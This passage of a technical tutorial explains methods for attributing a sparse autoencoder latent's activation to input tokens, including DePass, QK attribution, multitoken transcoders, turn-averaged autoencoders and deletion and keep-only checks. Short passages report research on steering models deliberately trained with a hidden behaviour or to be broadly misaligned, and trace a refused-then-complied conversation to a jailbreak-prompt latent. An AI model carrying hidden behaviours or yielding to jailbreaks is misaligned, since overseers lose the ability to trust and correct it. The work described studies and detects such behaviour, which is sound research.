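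Hong and colleagues avoid both gradients and replacement layers. DePass, which produced the earlier scores for the "climate change" latent, keeps a separate component for each input token and carries all the components forward through the model. The procedure has five steps:

1. At the embedding layer, give each token's whole vector to that token's component, and set the other components at that position to zero.
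2. At each normalisation, divide every component by the same factor, taken from the original run.
3. At each attention layer, move the components between positions with the original attention weights.
4. At each MLP layer, keep every neuron's original output and divide it among the components.
5. At the layer that the autoencoder reads, multiply each component at the target position by the latent's encoder direction.

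The scores add up to w · x, and one pass gives them for every latent at every position. The components take up a lot of memory, though. For 1,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the components for a single layer contain about 4 billion numbers, or 8 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

The fourth step, which involves the most judgement, splits each neuron's output among the components. DePass calculates how strongly each component pushes towards the neuron's input direction and turns these values into shares with a softmax. If the values are 2 for "river" and 1 for "muddy", the shares are 73% and 27%. For a neuron output of 2.0, "river" therefore gets 1.46 and "muddy" gets 0.54.

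A component that contributes nothing still gets a share, because e⁰ is 1. If the text contains 98 other tokens that contribute nothing to this neuron, they receive 91% of its output between them, and "river" gets only 0.14. The formula also gives shares to tokens after the target position, so we should exclude those first. Strong inputs make the shares less even, and the "climate change" scores look sensible, so this dilution may matter little in short texts, but it is a bigger concern in long ones.

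Hong and colleagues tested DePass by masking tokens. On factual questions and on sentences like those in Ge and colleagues' test, masking DePass's top-ranked tokens lowered the probability of Llama-2-13B's answer more than masking the top-ranked tokens from gradient-based and attention-based methods. When the team kept only the top-ranked tokens, all the methods did about equally well, with the attention-based ones slightly better.

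A second experiment is closer to explaining a latent. The team trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful content in the model's vectors, then used DePass to find the input tokens that contributed most to the classifier's direction. The same arithmetic applies to an encoder direction. They gave models questions with false information and masked 30% of the misleading tokens that each method identified. TACS, the comparison method, tests the vector at each position directly instead of tracing it back to the input.

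| Model and test | No added information | False information | Masking with TACS | Masking with DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CounterFact | 60.6% | 3.3% | 16.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, CounterFact | 57.5% | 10.2% | 25.7% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2-7B, TruthfulQA | 77.2% | 47.3% | 68.4% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 71.2% | 46.1% | 60.1% | 51.9% |

DePass raised accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and test, and it beat TACS in all but two, TruthfulQA with each of the Qwen2 models. This is good evidence that tracing a direction back to the input often finds tokens that matter. However, the tests measured the accuracy of the answers, which can improve even if the individual scores are wrong.

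### What frozen attention leaves out

All of these methods hold the attention weights constant, so their scores can differ greatly from the effect of deleting a word. In the running example, "muddy" supplies 1.5. If we delete it and the other attention scores stay the same, the weight on "river" rises from 0.6 to 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 0.857. "River" then supplies 4.29, and z falls by only 0.21, from 3.5 to 3.29.

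| What we delete | Direct feature attribution | Fall in z |
|---|---|---|
| "muddy" | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| "river" | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Both words | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| The positions that supply nothing | 0 | −0.5 |

For a single head, the fall in z after deleting position j is

A_j × (s_j − o) ÷ (1 − A_j)

where s_j is what the position would supply with a weight of 1 (5.0 for both words), and o is what the head supplies in total (4.5). Deletion therefore measures whether a position supplies more than the head's average. "Muddy" supplies only slightly more, so the head can easily do without it. The positions that supply nothing were taking attention away from the two words, and deleting them raises z.

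Ge and colleagues analysed a latent in GPT-2 Small on the text "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." The latent fires on the second "Web" and raises the probability of "M". One latent at the first "M" supplies 35% of this activation, and seven more there supply another 33%, mostly through an induction head in layer 5.

The induction head attends to that "M" because "Web" came before it. An earlier head, in layer 2, marks the position of "M" as following "Web", and the induction head matches this mark with the second "Web". The first "Web" therefore affects the latent by directing attention to "M", an effect that a score based on content alone would largely leave out. Replacing the first "Web" with an unrelated word should weaken the latent considerably, even with the first "M" still in place.

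### Why the head attended there

QK attribution applies the same kind of decomposition to the attention scores. A head calculates the score between the target position i and a source position j, before the softmax, as

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. If we write both vectors as sums of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

score(i, j) = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) × (d_aᵀ W_QK d_b) + terms for the biases and errors

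Each term is the amount that one latent at the target position and one at the source position together add to the score. In the WebM example, the largest terms pair a "Web" latent with a latent for tokens that follow "Web".

Suppose that one such term, from a single pair of latents, adds 0.69 to the score of "river" in the running example. Because e^0.69 is about 2, removing the pair halves the weight on "river" relative to the other positions. The new weights are 0.43 for "river", 0.43 for "muddy" and 0.14 for the rest, and z falls to 3.29. It would fall much further if "muddy" contributed nothing, so a pair's effect on z depends on what the competing positions contribute.

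Kamath and colleagues applied QK attribution to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", their earlier graph had shown only that the model took "Sally" from the first mention. QK attribution showed that the relevant heads attended more strongly to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. When the team removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents at "Sally" from only these heads' attention calculations, the model predicted common aunt names instead. The team had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of the rest, probably because other heads otherwise compensated.

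Another of their examples shows why the source position may not explain much. The model had to answer yes or no when asked whether a banana is yellow or, in a second version, red. In both versions, the latents that led to the answer drew heavily on the position of "banana", but through different heads. One group attended to "banana" when the colour matched and another when it didn't. Steering the input to these heads from "yellow" towards "red" changed the answer from yes to no. A list of source positions would put "banana" near the top for both versions without showing the comparison that decided the answer.

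QK attribution explains a position's attention score, but the position's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores one by one, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered. In models with rotary position encodings, the distance between the two tokens also affects the score, so the formula needs an adjustment.

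### Learning latents for attention itself

A multitoken transcoder replaces a whole attention layer. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, report preliminary results from 2025. Each of its latents has an encoder that reads the source positions, a fixed set of weights c_h for combining the model's heads, and a decoder that writes at the target position. The amount that reaches target position i is

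Σ_j (Σ_h c_h A_ij^h) × f_j

where f_j is the latent's activation at source position j. The sum already has one term per source position, so the attribution is part of the latent's definition.

The team trained transcoders with 100,000 latents on an 18-layer model. Many latents had clear attention patterns, including one that attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. When the team restricted each latent to a single head, the transcoder needed about two to four times as many active latents for the same accuracy. This suggests that models spread many attention behaviours over several heads, so it makes sense to sum the heads' contributions before ranking source positions.

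Multitoken transcoders take their attention weights from the original model, so they show what information a head moved and where it came from, but not why the head attended there. To explain the attention itself, Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn matching pairs of query and key latents. About a thousand induction latents accounted for nearly all of the pairs' effect, and the researchers struggled to reproduce the original attention patterns with a reasonably small number of active latents. Kamath and colleagues later considered multitoken transcoders for their graphs but chose residual-stream autoencoders because the transcoders' errors accumulated across layers.

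*Feature-Resolved Attention* (Manning-Coe, Aljaafari et al., 2026) also divides attention into contributions from individual latents, and uses these to steer models deliberately trained to misbehave. In TinyStories-33M, a small model with a hidden behaviour, the paper reports suppressing that behaviour completely and recovering the original text word for word in 20% of cases. In models that become broadly misaligned, changing where the heads attended gave close to 40% more control than conventional steering. These results suggest that the models use what the decomposition identifies, and that where a head attends can matter as much as what it copies. However, the experiments test the effect on the models' behaviour, not whether the method finds the source tokens behind a particular latent's activation.

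## Long documents and conversations

A contract or a long chat may have 4,000 source tokens before the target position. At that length, the choice of method depends largely on how many times each method has to run the model.

| Method | Work for 4,000 source tokens, after the original run |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward and 50 backward passes |
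| Truncation at every length | About 4,000 forward passes, on half the text on average |
| Leave-one-out | 4,000 forward passes |
| All pairs of tokens | About 8 million forward passes |

At ten passes a second, the leave-one-out scores take about seven minutes and the pairs more than nine days.

Leave-one-out tests can run faster than the table suggests. Because of the causal mask, replacing a token changes nothing at earlier positions, so Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, store the model's attention keys and values for the earlier text and reuse them. This halves the computation in theory and made their tests about 1.6 times faster in practice. It doesn't work for truncation, because cutting off the start changes the vectors at every remaining position. With a latent, we can also stop each run at the layer the autoencoder reads.

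Methods that trace attention may run out of memory first. DePass's storage grows with the square of the text's length, so 8 gigabytes per layer at 1,000 tokens becomes about 130 at 4,000. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) notes that interpretability research typically uses short contexts, and calls texts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge. Its method retrains the model to attend to less. A Llama 3.2 1B model with an 8,192-token window kept about 0.4% of its attention patterns active and still scored 0.919 on a long-context retrieval test, against 0.918 for the ordinary version. That should leave far fewer positions to trace, but any attribution would explain the retrained model rather than the original.

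### From paragraphs to words

For most long texts, I would extend the sentence-to-word search to larger units:

1. Divide the text into paragraphs, or a conversation into turns. Add up the gradient-times-activation scores within each one. Then replace each one with neutral text of the same length and measure z.
2. Keep the paragraphs that score highly on either test, and replace their sentences one at a time.
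3. Replace single words in the highest-scoring sentences, and report these measured changes.
4. Replace everything that the search discarded, all at once, to check for missed causes.

Suppose the 4,000 tokens form 40 paragraphs, each with five 20-token sentences. If we keep two paragraphs and then two sentences, the replacements take 40 + 10 + 40 = 90 runs instead of 4,000. The last step matters most when two paragraphs repeat the same fact, since each may score zero when replaced alone.

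Liu and colleagues use a similar search to attribute a model's answers. It relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several paragraphs, the two correlated at 0.97. This relationship may hold less well for a latent's activation, so it is worth comparing the two numbers for a few paragraphs.

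Two of their shortcuts suit latents less well. One joins the highest-scoring paragraphs into a shorter text before scoring sentences, which moves the target to a new position. The other uses smaller models from the same family as stand-ins, which contributes to their largest speed-up, over 300 times. A latent belongs to an autoencoder trained on one particular model, so a smaller model has no exact counterpart to measure.

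The search works best when only a few distant tokens matter. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) gave a model only the most recent tokens and a handful of selected earlier ones, and found evidence that next-token predictions depend on few distant tokens. But the texts were only 128 tokens long, and a latent for a document's topic could easily depend on many distant tokens.

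### When bisection is valid

Bisection finds the minimal context, meaning the shortest run of final tokens on which the latent still fires, with far fewer truncations than testing every length. In a 4,000-token context, we first test the last 2,000 tokens. If the latent fires, we test the last 1,000 next, and otherwise the last 3,000. Halving the range each time takes about 12 runs.

Bisection finds the shortest context that activates the latent only if the activation never falls as the context gets longer. Suppose the last 50 tokens are enough to activate the latent, a sentence 900 tokens back suppresses it, and another sentence 2,500 tokens back restores it. Bisection starts at 2,000 tokens, finds the latent inactive, and searches only longer contexts. It reports a minimal context of 2,500 tokens, although 50 are enough.

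It is safer to start by testing lengths that double each time (1, 2, 4 and so on, then the full text), which takes 13 runs. In this example, the latent would fire at 64 to 512 tokens, stop at 1,024 and 2,048, and fire again at 4,000. If z rises at every step, we can bisect between the two lengths where it crosses the threshold, though we could still miss a dip between two tested lengths.

### A cause spread over the whole text

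Some latents have no source token worth naming. Suppose the current token contributes 1.0 to z, each of the 4,000 earlier tokens contributes 0.001, and the bias subtracts 2.0:

z = 1.0 + 4,000 × 0.001 − 2.0 = 3.0

Replacing one word changes z by 0.001, far less than z varies with the choice of filler word. Replacing one of the 40 paragraphs changes it by 0.1. If we keep only the two best paragraphs and replace the rest, z falls to −0.8 and the latent stops firing. Bisection with a 50% threshold doesn't help either, because it returns a minimal context of about 2,500 tokens even though nothing special happens at that point in the text.

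We can recognise this case by replacing a random half of the paragraphs several times. Here z falls to about 1.0 whichever half we replace, whereas a single key sentence would produce two clearly different values, depending on whether it was replaced. Replacement works better than deletion because deleting a paragraph can shift attention to similar ones and leave z unchanged.

### Turn-averaged autoencoders

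For a cause like this, a whole turn is a more natural source than a token. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, train an autoencoder on the average of the residual stream vectors in one turn T:

x̄ = (1/|T|) × Σ_t x_t

where |T| is the number of tokens in the turn. The architecture and the reconstruction loss stay the same. The idea is that details of individual words mostly cancel in the average, while topic, tone and behaviour remain. Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the work, gives a practical motive too: even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations to interpret.

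The experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a large collection of chatbot conversations. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents, with an average of 128 active at a time. One example was a puzzle answer that wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The strongest per-token latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged ones included one labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles".

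In a larger comparison, a language model judge usually rated turn-averaged latents as describing a turn more completely. Per-token latents were better for picking out the right turn from ten candidates (95% against 74%), because they often referred to particular words. The completeness result depends somewhat on the judge. In one setup, the judge's choices were no better than chance, but in three others, it favoured the turn-averaged latents.

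The two kinds of autoencoder are not interchangeable. The team divided the squared reconstruction error by the mean squared size of the vectors, so an autoencoder that always outputs zeros would score 1. On turn averages, the turn-averaged autoencoder scored 0.097 and the per-token one 0.355. On single tokens, the turn-averaged autoencoder scored 1.799, worse than outputting zeros. A third, "nested" design trains half of its latents to reconstruct the average and all of them to reconstruct single tokens. On each task, it did nearly as well as the autoencoder designed for it.

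### Attribution graphs with one node per turn

Der and colleagues use these latents to build attribution graphs. An edge from latent A in one turn to latent B in another has the weight

W(A→B) = (1/|T_A|) × Σ_t a_t × (d_A · g_t)

The weight from latent A to latent B is gradient times activation, averaged over the n tokens of A's turn, or (1/n) Σ a_t (d_A · g_t). Here a_t is A's activation at token t, d_A is A's decoder direction, and g_t is the gradient of B's average pre-activation with respect to the residual stream at token t. For a turn-averaged latent, a_t is the same at every token. If a_t is 2.0 in a four-token turn and the products d_A · g_t are 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, the weight is 2.0 × 0.4 ÷ 4 = 0.2.

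Dividing by |T_A| gives a 500-token turn the same weight as a five-token turn with the same effect per token, although the longer turn contributes 100 times as much in total. Multiplying by |T_A| restores the total, which is needed to compute shares of z. The printed formula for g_t also uses a direction written like B's decoder direction, but the pre-activation depends on the encoder direction. To explain an ordinary latent at one target position, we can keep the turn-averaged sources but start the backward pass from that latent's own z.

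A per-turn graph is much smaller than a per-token graph. With four layers and 128 active latents per layer, a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens has about 5,000 possible nodes in a per-turn graph and 128,000 in a per-token graph. If the same 10 turns contained 4,000 tokens, the per-token graph would have about 2 million possible nodes, while the per-turn graph would still have about 5,000.

In one 14-turn conversation, the model first refused, then complied, and finally repeated itself. The team traced the repetition back to a latent for jailbreak prompts, then to earlier latents for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers. The per-token version led instead to "chemical compound names" and "JSON". The team assembled the explanation by hand, and only for this conversation.

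### Twelve paragraphs and eight queries

A more controlled test used a system prompt with 12 paragraphs, each containing a different instruction. The team used Claude to write eight queries, each aimed at one paragraph, and measured what share of the prompt's attribution came from that paragraph. They compared this with the paragraph's share under a neutral query. The test attributes the model's output to the paragraphs, so it is not direct evidence about attributing a single latent's activation.

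| Query | Share under the neutral query | Shift, turn-averaged (points) | Shift, per-token (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's name and creator | 20.2% | +1.8 | +1.9 |
| Feeling hopeless | 6.2% | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| A multiplication | 6.2% | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| An election | 8.5% | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| An event after the knowledge cutoff | 5.1% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| A pasta recipe | 9.1% | +0.5 | +0.6 |
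| A sonnet | 4.4% | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Fish near coral reefs | 13.8% | +0.3 | +0.4 |

(The first column of percentages is for the turn-averaged autoencoder.)

All eight shifts went in the expected direction, but they were tiny. When the user asked for a sonnet, the share for the paragraph about poetry rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, still well below the 8.3% it would get from an equal split, so the shares alone would not have singled it out. Per-token autoencoders gave shifts just as large, so the turn-averaged version made the graph smaller but no more sensitive. The team did not report removing the paragraphs to see whether the answers changed.

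The edge weights were tested with 36,000 interventions, covering the 40 strongest edges between layers in each of 300 conversations for each of three kinds of autoencoder. Each intervention added a unit vector along the source latent's decoder direction at every token of that latent's turn, and the effect was the resulting change in the target latent's pre-activation. The sign of the weight matched the sign of the effect almost every time, and in at least 95% of cases in any one graph. Their sizes also correlated, though less well for turn-averaged latents than for the others, and less well in longer conversations. Adding a vector tests the slope around the original run, not the effect of removing the source latent, and the strongest edges may not be typical of the rest.

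### Running an autoencoder beyond its training length

All of these methods assume that the latent responds to the same thing at token 4,000 as it did in training, but many autoencoders were trained only on shorter texts. In an extreme case, Gao and colleagues used 64-token texts to train autoencoders for GPT-2 and GPT-4.

In early tests from 2024, GPT-2 small autoencoders trained on 128-token texts broke down at later positions, where many more latents became active and reconstruction error rose sharply, especially in the early layers. GPT-2's learned position vectors probably explain part of this, since the autoencoders' training did not include the vectors for later positions.

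A newer set of autoencoders did much better the same year. *Llama Scope* (2024) trained them on Llama-3.1-8B's activations over 1,024-token texts, then tested them on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. This decline is mild at eight times the training length, but individual latents may have changed much more than the averages show.

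The usual score, the share of variance an autoencoder fails to explain, can make it look worse on long texts even when its reconstruction of most directions has not declined. Delisle and Tan later ran a released Pythia-160M autoencoder on texts of different lengths, and the unexplained share rose from 2.4% at 128 tokens to 11.9% at 2,049. The autoencoder reconstructs one direction, dominated by outsized vectors, almost perfectly. That direction accounted for 88% of the variance in the short texts but only 33% in the long ones. Outside it, the unexplained share fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%.

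For a single latent, a longer version of the neutral-token test for position shifts is more informative than an average. We can put the target sentence after 50 tokens of unrelated text, then after 3,000, and record the reconstruction error, the number of active latents, and z at the target position.

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the decoder reads a running state that accumulates earlier activations. The autoencoder can therefore carry a latent's state forward, leaving it above zero at the target position even if the model's own attention moved nothing. Most of these carried values are small and contribute little to the reconstruction, but we should still separate them from what the encoder read at the target position before looking for source tokens.

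### Active latents in longer texts

The set of active latents also changes with text length for reasons unrelated to faults in the autoencoder. In September 2025, Anthropic compared the latents active on a text with those active on its translation. The overlap, measured as the number of latents active on both divided by the number active on either, grew as the texts got longer.

The researchers considered two explanations. Longer texts might simply produce more activations unrelated to meaning, such as weak spurious ones or those of latents that track position in the text. Or the model might build a fuller representation of the text's meaning as it processes more of it, and this representation might be much the same in both languages.

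To separate these explanations, Anthropic compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs. The last sentences usually had more overlap, even though they weren't longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Both results favour the second explanation, since position latents would raise the overlap for unrelated texts too. Anthropic describes the work as preliminary and doesn't identify which latents cause the increase.

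If the explanation is right, some of the latents active late in a paragraph depend gradually on the text before it, and truncation will change many of them at once. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that the model's own vectors also change with length. On reasoning problems with longer inputs, the final layer's vectors became sparser, while those in the middle layers stayed relatively stable. An autoencoder on the final layer therefore needs the length check more than one on a middle layer.

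## Checking an attribution against interventions

An attribution implies that changing the highest-ranked words should change z more than changing other words. The checks below test this prediction, in the order it makes sense to run them.

### Deleting and keeping the top-ranked words

The first two checks use the same ranking in opposite directions. We rank the source words by signed score, highest first, and leave the current token in place throughout.

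1. **Deletion.** Replace the top k words with neutral filler and record z. Repeat for larger k.
2. **Keep-only.** Start with filler in place of every source word, put back the top k words and record z.

If z_full is the value for the original text and z_none the value with every source word replaced, the scores are

D(k) = (z_full − z_without top k) ÷ (z_full − z_none)

K(k) = (z_with only top k − z_none) ÷ (z_full − z_none)

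For a good ranking, both curves rise quickly towards 100%. If z_full and z_none are nearly equal, the division is unreliable, so we should look at the raw values instead.

*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) gives comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the usual versions for a classifier's output. Both are plain drops in probability, so low sufficiency is good there. Hong and colleagues divide the drop by the original probability. That suits a quantity that can't be negative, but z can be, so the formulas above use z_none as a reference point.

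Here is a ranking for a latent that fires on "bank" after 40 earlier words. All the numbers are invented.

| k | Word added to the set | Attribution score | z, top k replaced | D(k) | z, only top k kept | K(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | – | 4.0 | 0% | −1.0 | 0% |
| 1 | river | 2.0 | 2.0 | 40% | 1.0 | 40% |
| 2 | muddy | 1.3 | 0.5 | 70% | 3.0 | 80% |
| 3 | rain | 0.9 | 0.5 | 70% | 3.0 | 80% |
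| 4 | flooded | 0.4 | 0.0 | 80% | 3.5 | 90% |
| 40 | all the rest | 0.4 in total | −1.0 | 100% | 4.0 | 100% |

"River" and "muddy" pass both checks. On their own they bring z to 3.0, which is 75% of its original strength. "Rain" fails both because neither replacing nor restoring it changes z at that step. The summed scores have the same problem. The top two scores sum to 3.3, and replacing those tokens lowers z by 3.5. Including the third token raises the sum to 4.2, but z still falls by 3.5.

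K above D is a sign that words are redundant, and the reverse is a sign that they work together. At k = 2, K is 10 points higher than D because the other 38 words add 1.5 when "river" and "muddy" are missing but only 1.0 when they are present.

The result can depend on k, so researchers commonly average over several values. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) uses the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In the example, the average over the first four steps is 65% for D and 72.5% for K. If all 40 words contributed independently, a random order would average about 6%.

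For a latent, it is better to rank tokens by signed score and plot the raw curve. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies model outputs, instead ranks tokens by the absolute value of their scores and makes each curve monotonic by taking a running minimum or maximum. Applied to a latent, this method would rank a token that suppresses the latent high on the list, and the running minimum would hide the rise in z when we remove that token.

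Both curves also depend only on how the scores rank the words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) attributes its own method's slightly worse insertion results to this, since the method spreads its scores over more words and a little noise can change their ranking. The same could happen with a latent that depends on a whole paragraph. In that case, it is fairer to compare the sum of the scores with the measured fall, as we did for "rain".

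### Random words at matched distances

Replacing any two words may change z a little, so we need to know how much. The control is to replace k random words from the same text, chosen to lie about as far from the target as the top-ranked ones, and repeat this many times. The two scores are

excess = D(top k) − average D(random k)

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random sets)

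Suppose 19 random pairs lower z by 0.3 on average and by 0.9 at most. The excess is 70% − 6% = 64%, and p is 1/20 = 0.05.

Matching the comparison words on distance matters because some methods favour certain positions regardless of the text. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) studies this bias and a bias towards particular words, and argues that both can come from the attribution method, the type of model and even the random seed. Nearby words often affect a latent more than distant ones, so a method that always ranked the last few words highest would beat random words drawn from the whole text, but it shouldn't beat random words at the same distance. Matching content words with content words also helps, since replacing "the" rarely changes much.

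*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applies the same principle to latents. It compares the damage from switching off latents tied to a single token with the damage from switching off random latents of similar activation strength. Switching off the single-token latents did more damage than switching off their controls, even among the weakest quarter. The experiment measured how latents affect the predicted token, so only its design applies to source words.

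### Another replacement

The next check is to repeat the deletion curve with a different replacement and report the difference, |D_A(k) − D_B(k)|. If neutral filler gives 70% at k = 2 and plausible substitutes give 66%, the result doesn't depend much on the choice of replacement. If deleting the words outright gives only 30%, a likely reason is that attention has moved to the remaining words.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) partly erases tokens instead of replacing them. Its deletion test sets random entries of each token's embedding to zero, and more of them for tokens with higher attribution scores. The test uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, but it needs scores between 0 and 1, so it has no natural way to handle a token that suppresses the latent.

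### Randomised weights

An attribution method might highlight rare words, or the start of each sentence, without using anything the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones, either in one layer at a time or in successive layers until the whole model is random. If the method depends on what the model has learned, its scores should change. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, some popular image attribution methods failed this test.

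For a latent, we randomise the model's layers below the autoencoder, keep the encoder direction, and attribute z again even if the latent no longer fires. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of n words:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a word's two ranks. If four words rank 1, 2, 3, 4 with the trained weights and 3, 1, 4, 2 with random ones, the squared differences sum to 10 and ρ is 0, as we would hope. The current token should be left out of this ranking. Its embedding reaches the target position through the residual stream whatever the weights are, so it can score highly in both models.

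*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) warns that the original tests ignored the signs of the scores, which may have skewed some results. It also warns that a method can fail because of the task rather than because it ignores the weights. Passing is also weak evidence, since a method that assigned scores at random would pass easily. A useful companion test keeps the trained model but switches to another latent's encoder direction. If the ranking of tokens barely changes, the scores depend more on the text than on the latent.

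### Direct tests on latents

Han and colleagues ran a keep-only check on latents in an image model, using image patches. A version of relevance propagation designed for attention ranked the patches best, ahead of integrated gradients, Kernel SHAP and plain gradients. Even for latents that fire in the same place as their cause, ranking patches by attribution worked modestly better than ranking them by activation.

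A search for the same test on language models found none. Han and colleagues themselves leave text to future work. Two studies of text come close:

- *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) inserts three of a latent's most activating tokens into unrelated text and measures the rise in activation with Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. This does measure the effect of tokens on a latent, but the tokens come from a list of averages over many texts and not from an attribution of one text.
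- *Tokenized SAEs* predicts which single tokens activate latents in layer 8 of GPT-2. Among the latents that a single token can activate, the prediction matched the strongest token for 39% and at least one activating token for 66%. Earlier words play no part in this test.

We therefore don't know how often gradient times activation or frozen attention identifies the right source word for a text latent. The next best evidence comes from studies that compare gradient-based scores with interventions elsewhere in the model.

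### SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input

Xie and Al-Moubayed measured the effect of latents on the model's output. They trained two small classifiers, a linear one and a neural network, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the latents in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They scored each latent's influence on the classifier with SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values), integrated gradients, and gradient times the input's difference from its average. They then increased each of 116 latents at the last token and measured how much this changed GPT-2's tendency to predict "wonderful" over "awful".

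The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects. Asterisks mark the results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Classifier | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three methods (identical here) | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | The classifier's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
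| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The scores weakly indicated which latents mattered but did not indicate whether a latent pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful". Even the weak result is fragile, since none of the correlations remained significant after correction when the team repeated the test with ten random samples of 20 latents.

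However, the team deliberately compared attribution scores for the classifier with the effects of interventions on the language model, to see whether the explanations held for the model itself. A poor match could therefore come from the classifier using the latents differently from GPT-2, as well as from errors in the attribution methods.

The team also found that scores for each sentence seemed to predict the size of ablation effects much better than scores averaged over many sentences, but the advantage disappeared when they considered only active latents. Switching off an inactive latent has no effect, so scores can correlate with the effects just by reflecting which latents are active. Any comparison of scores with ablation effects can have this problem. In a test of source words, for example, dozens of words with no score and no effect could inflate the correlation. It is safer to calculate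 the correlation over only the words that are important by either method.

The study's most relevant test used 100 pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. The team either deleted a sentence's only sentiment word or appended a short clause containing one, and recorded which latents changed. They then calculated the probability that a changed latent had a higher score than an unchanged one, which would be 50% for random guessing. The probability was 79% for insertions and 52% for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents.

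This shows that editing one word can change latents in ways the scores don't capture. It doesn't test an attribution to words, because the scores estimate each latent's effect on the classifier. The design would be easy to adapt for that by calculating the edited word's score for each latent's z and comparing it with the measured change.

### Gradient predictions in four models

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, also measured how latents affect outputs, and gradients predicted the effects much better. They studied GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. They calculated the gradient prediction by multiplying the slope of the answer's log-probability by the planned change to the latent. They compared it with a prediction from linear probes, which use only the correlation between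 a latent's activation and the output.

Among the single-latent ablations that had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probes did so in 17% to 35%. The comparison puts the probes at a disadvantage because a prediction of zero counts as wrong, and the probes read only the last position while many of the latents fire only at earlier ones.

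In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top latent in a statistical ranking barely changed this probability, but switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403. Estimates from a single backward pass were close to both results, although the researchers chose this example after the main analysis.

The most likely reason for the contrast with Xie and Al-Moubayed is that Guo and colleagues took the gradient of the same quantity they later measured. For a latent, this means taking the gradient of z and checking it against measured changes in z in the same text.

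The gradient's accuracy also depended on the size of the change. For small steps along a latent's direction, the predicted and measured effects were almost identical. When the step was as large as the latent's highest activation, their signs still nearly always agreed. At five times that size, the measured effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted amount. Replacing a word changes its whole embedding and affects every layer below the autoencoder, so we have no reason to expect 91% to 97% accuracy for source words. We can test how far the estimate holds in a given text by moving the word's embedding a tenth, half and then all the way to the replacement, and comparing z with the prediction each time.

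### Latents near the cutoff

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how latents affect those in the next layer at the same position, with all other positions held fixed. The study covers five pairs of TopK autoencoders for small Pythia models. Switching off one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, and the latents that switched on or off accounted for most of the total change in activations. An ordinary attribution graph treats the set of active latents as fixed.

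Li's correction adds the predicted change to every pre-activation, including those of inactive latents, and then chooses the top k again. On the main pair, this lowered the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. For a pair of ReLU autoencoders, the error was 0.075 even without the correction, because a ReLU activation falls continuously to zero instead of dropping there abruptly from the top-k cutoff.

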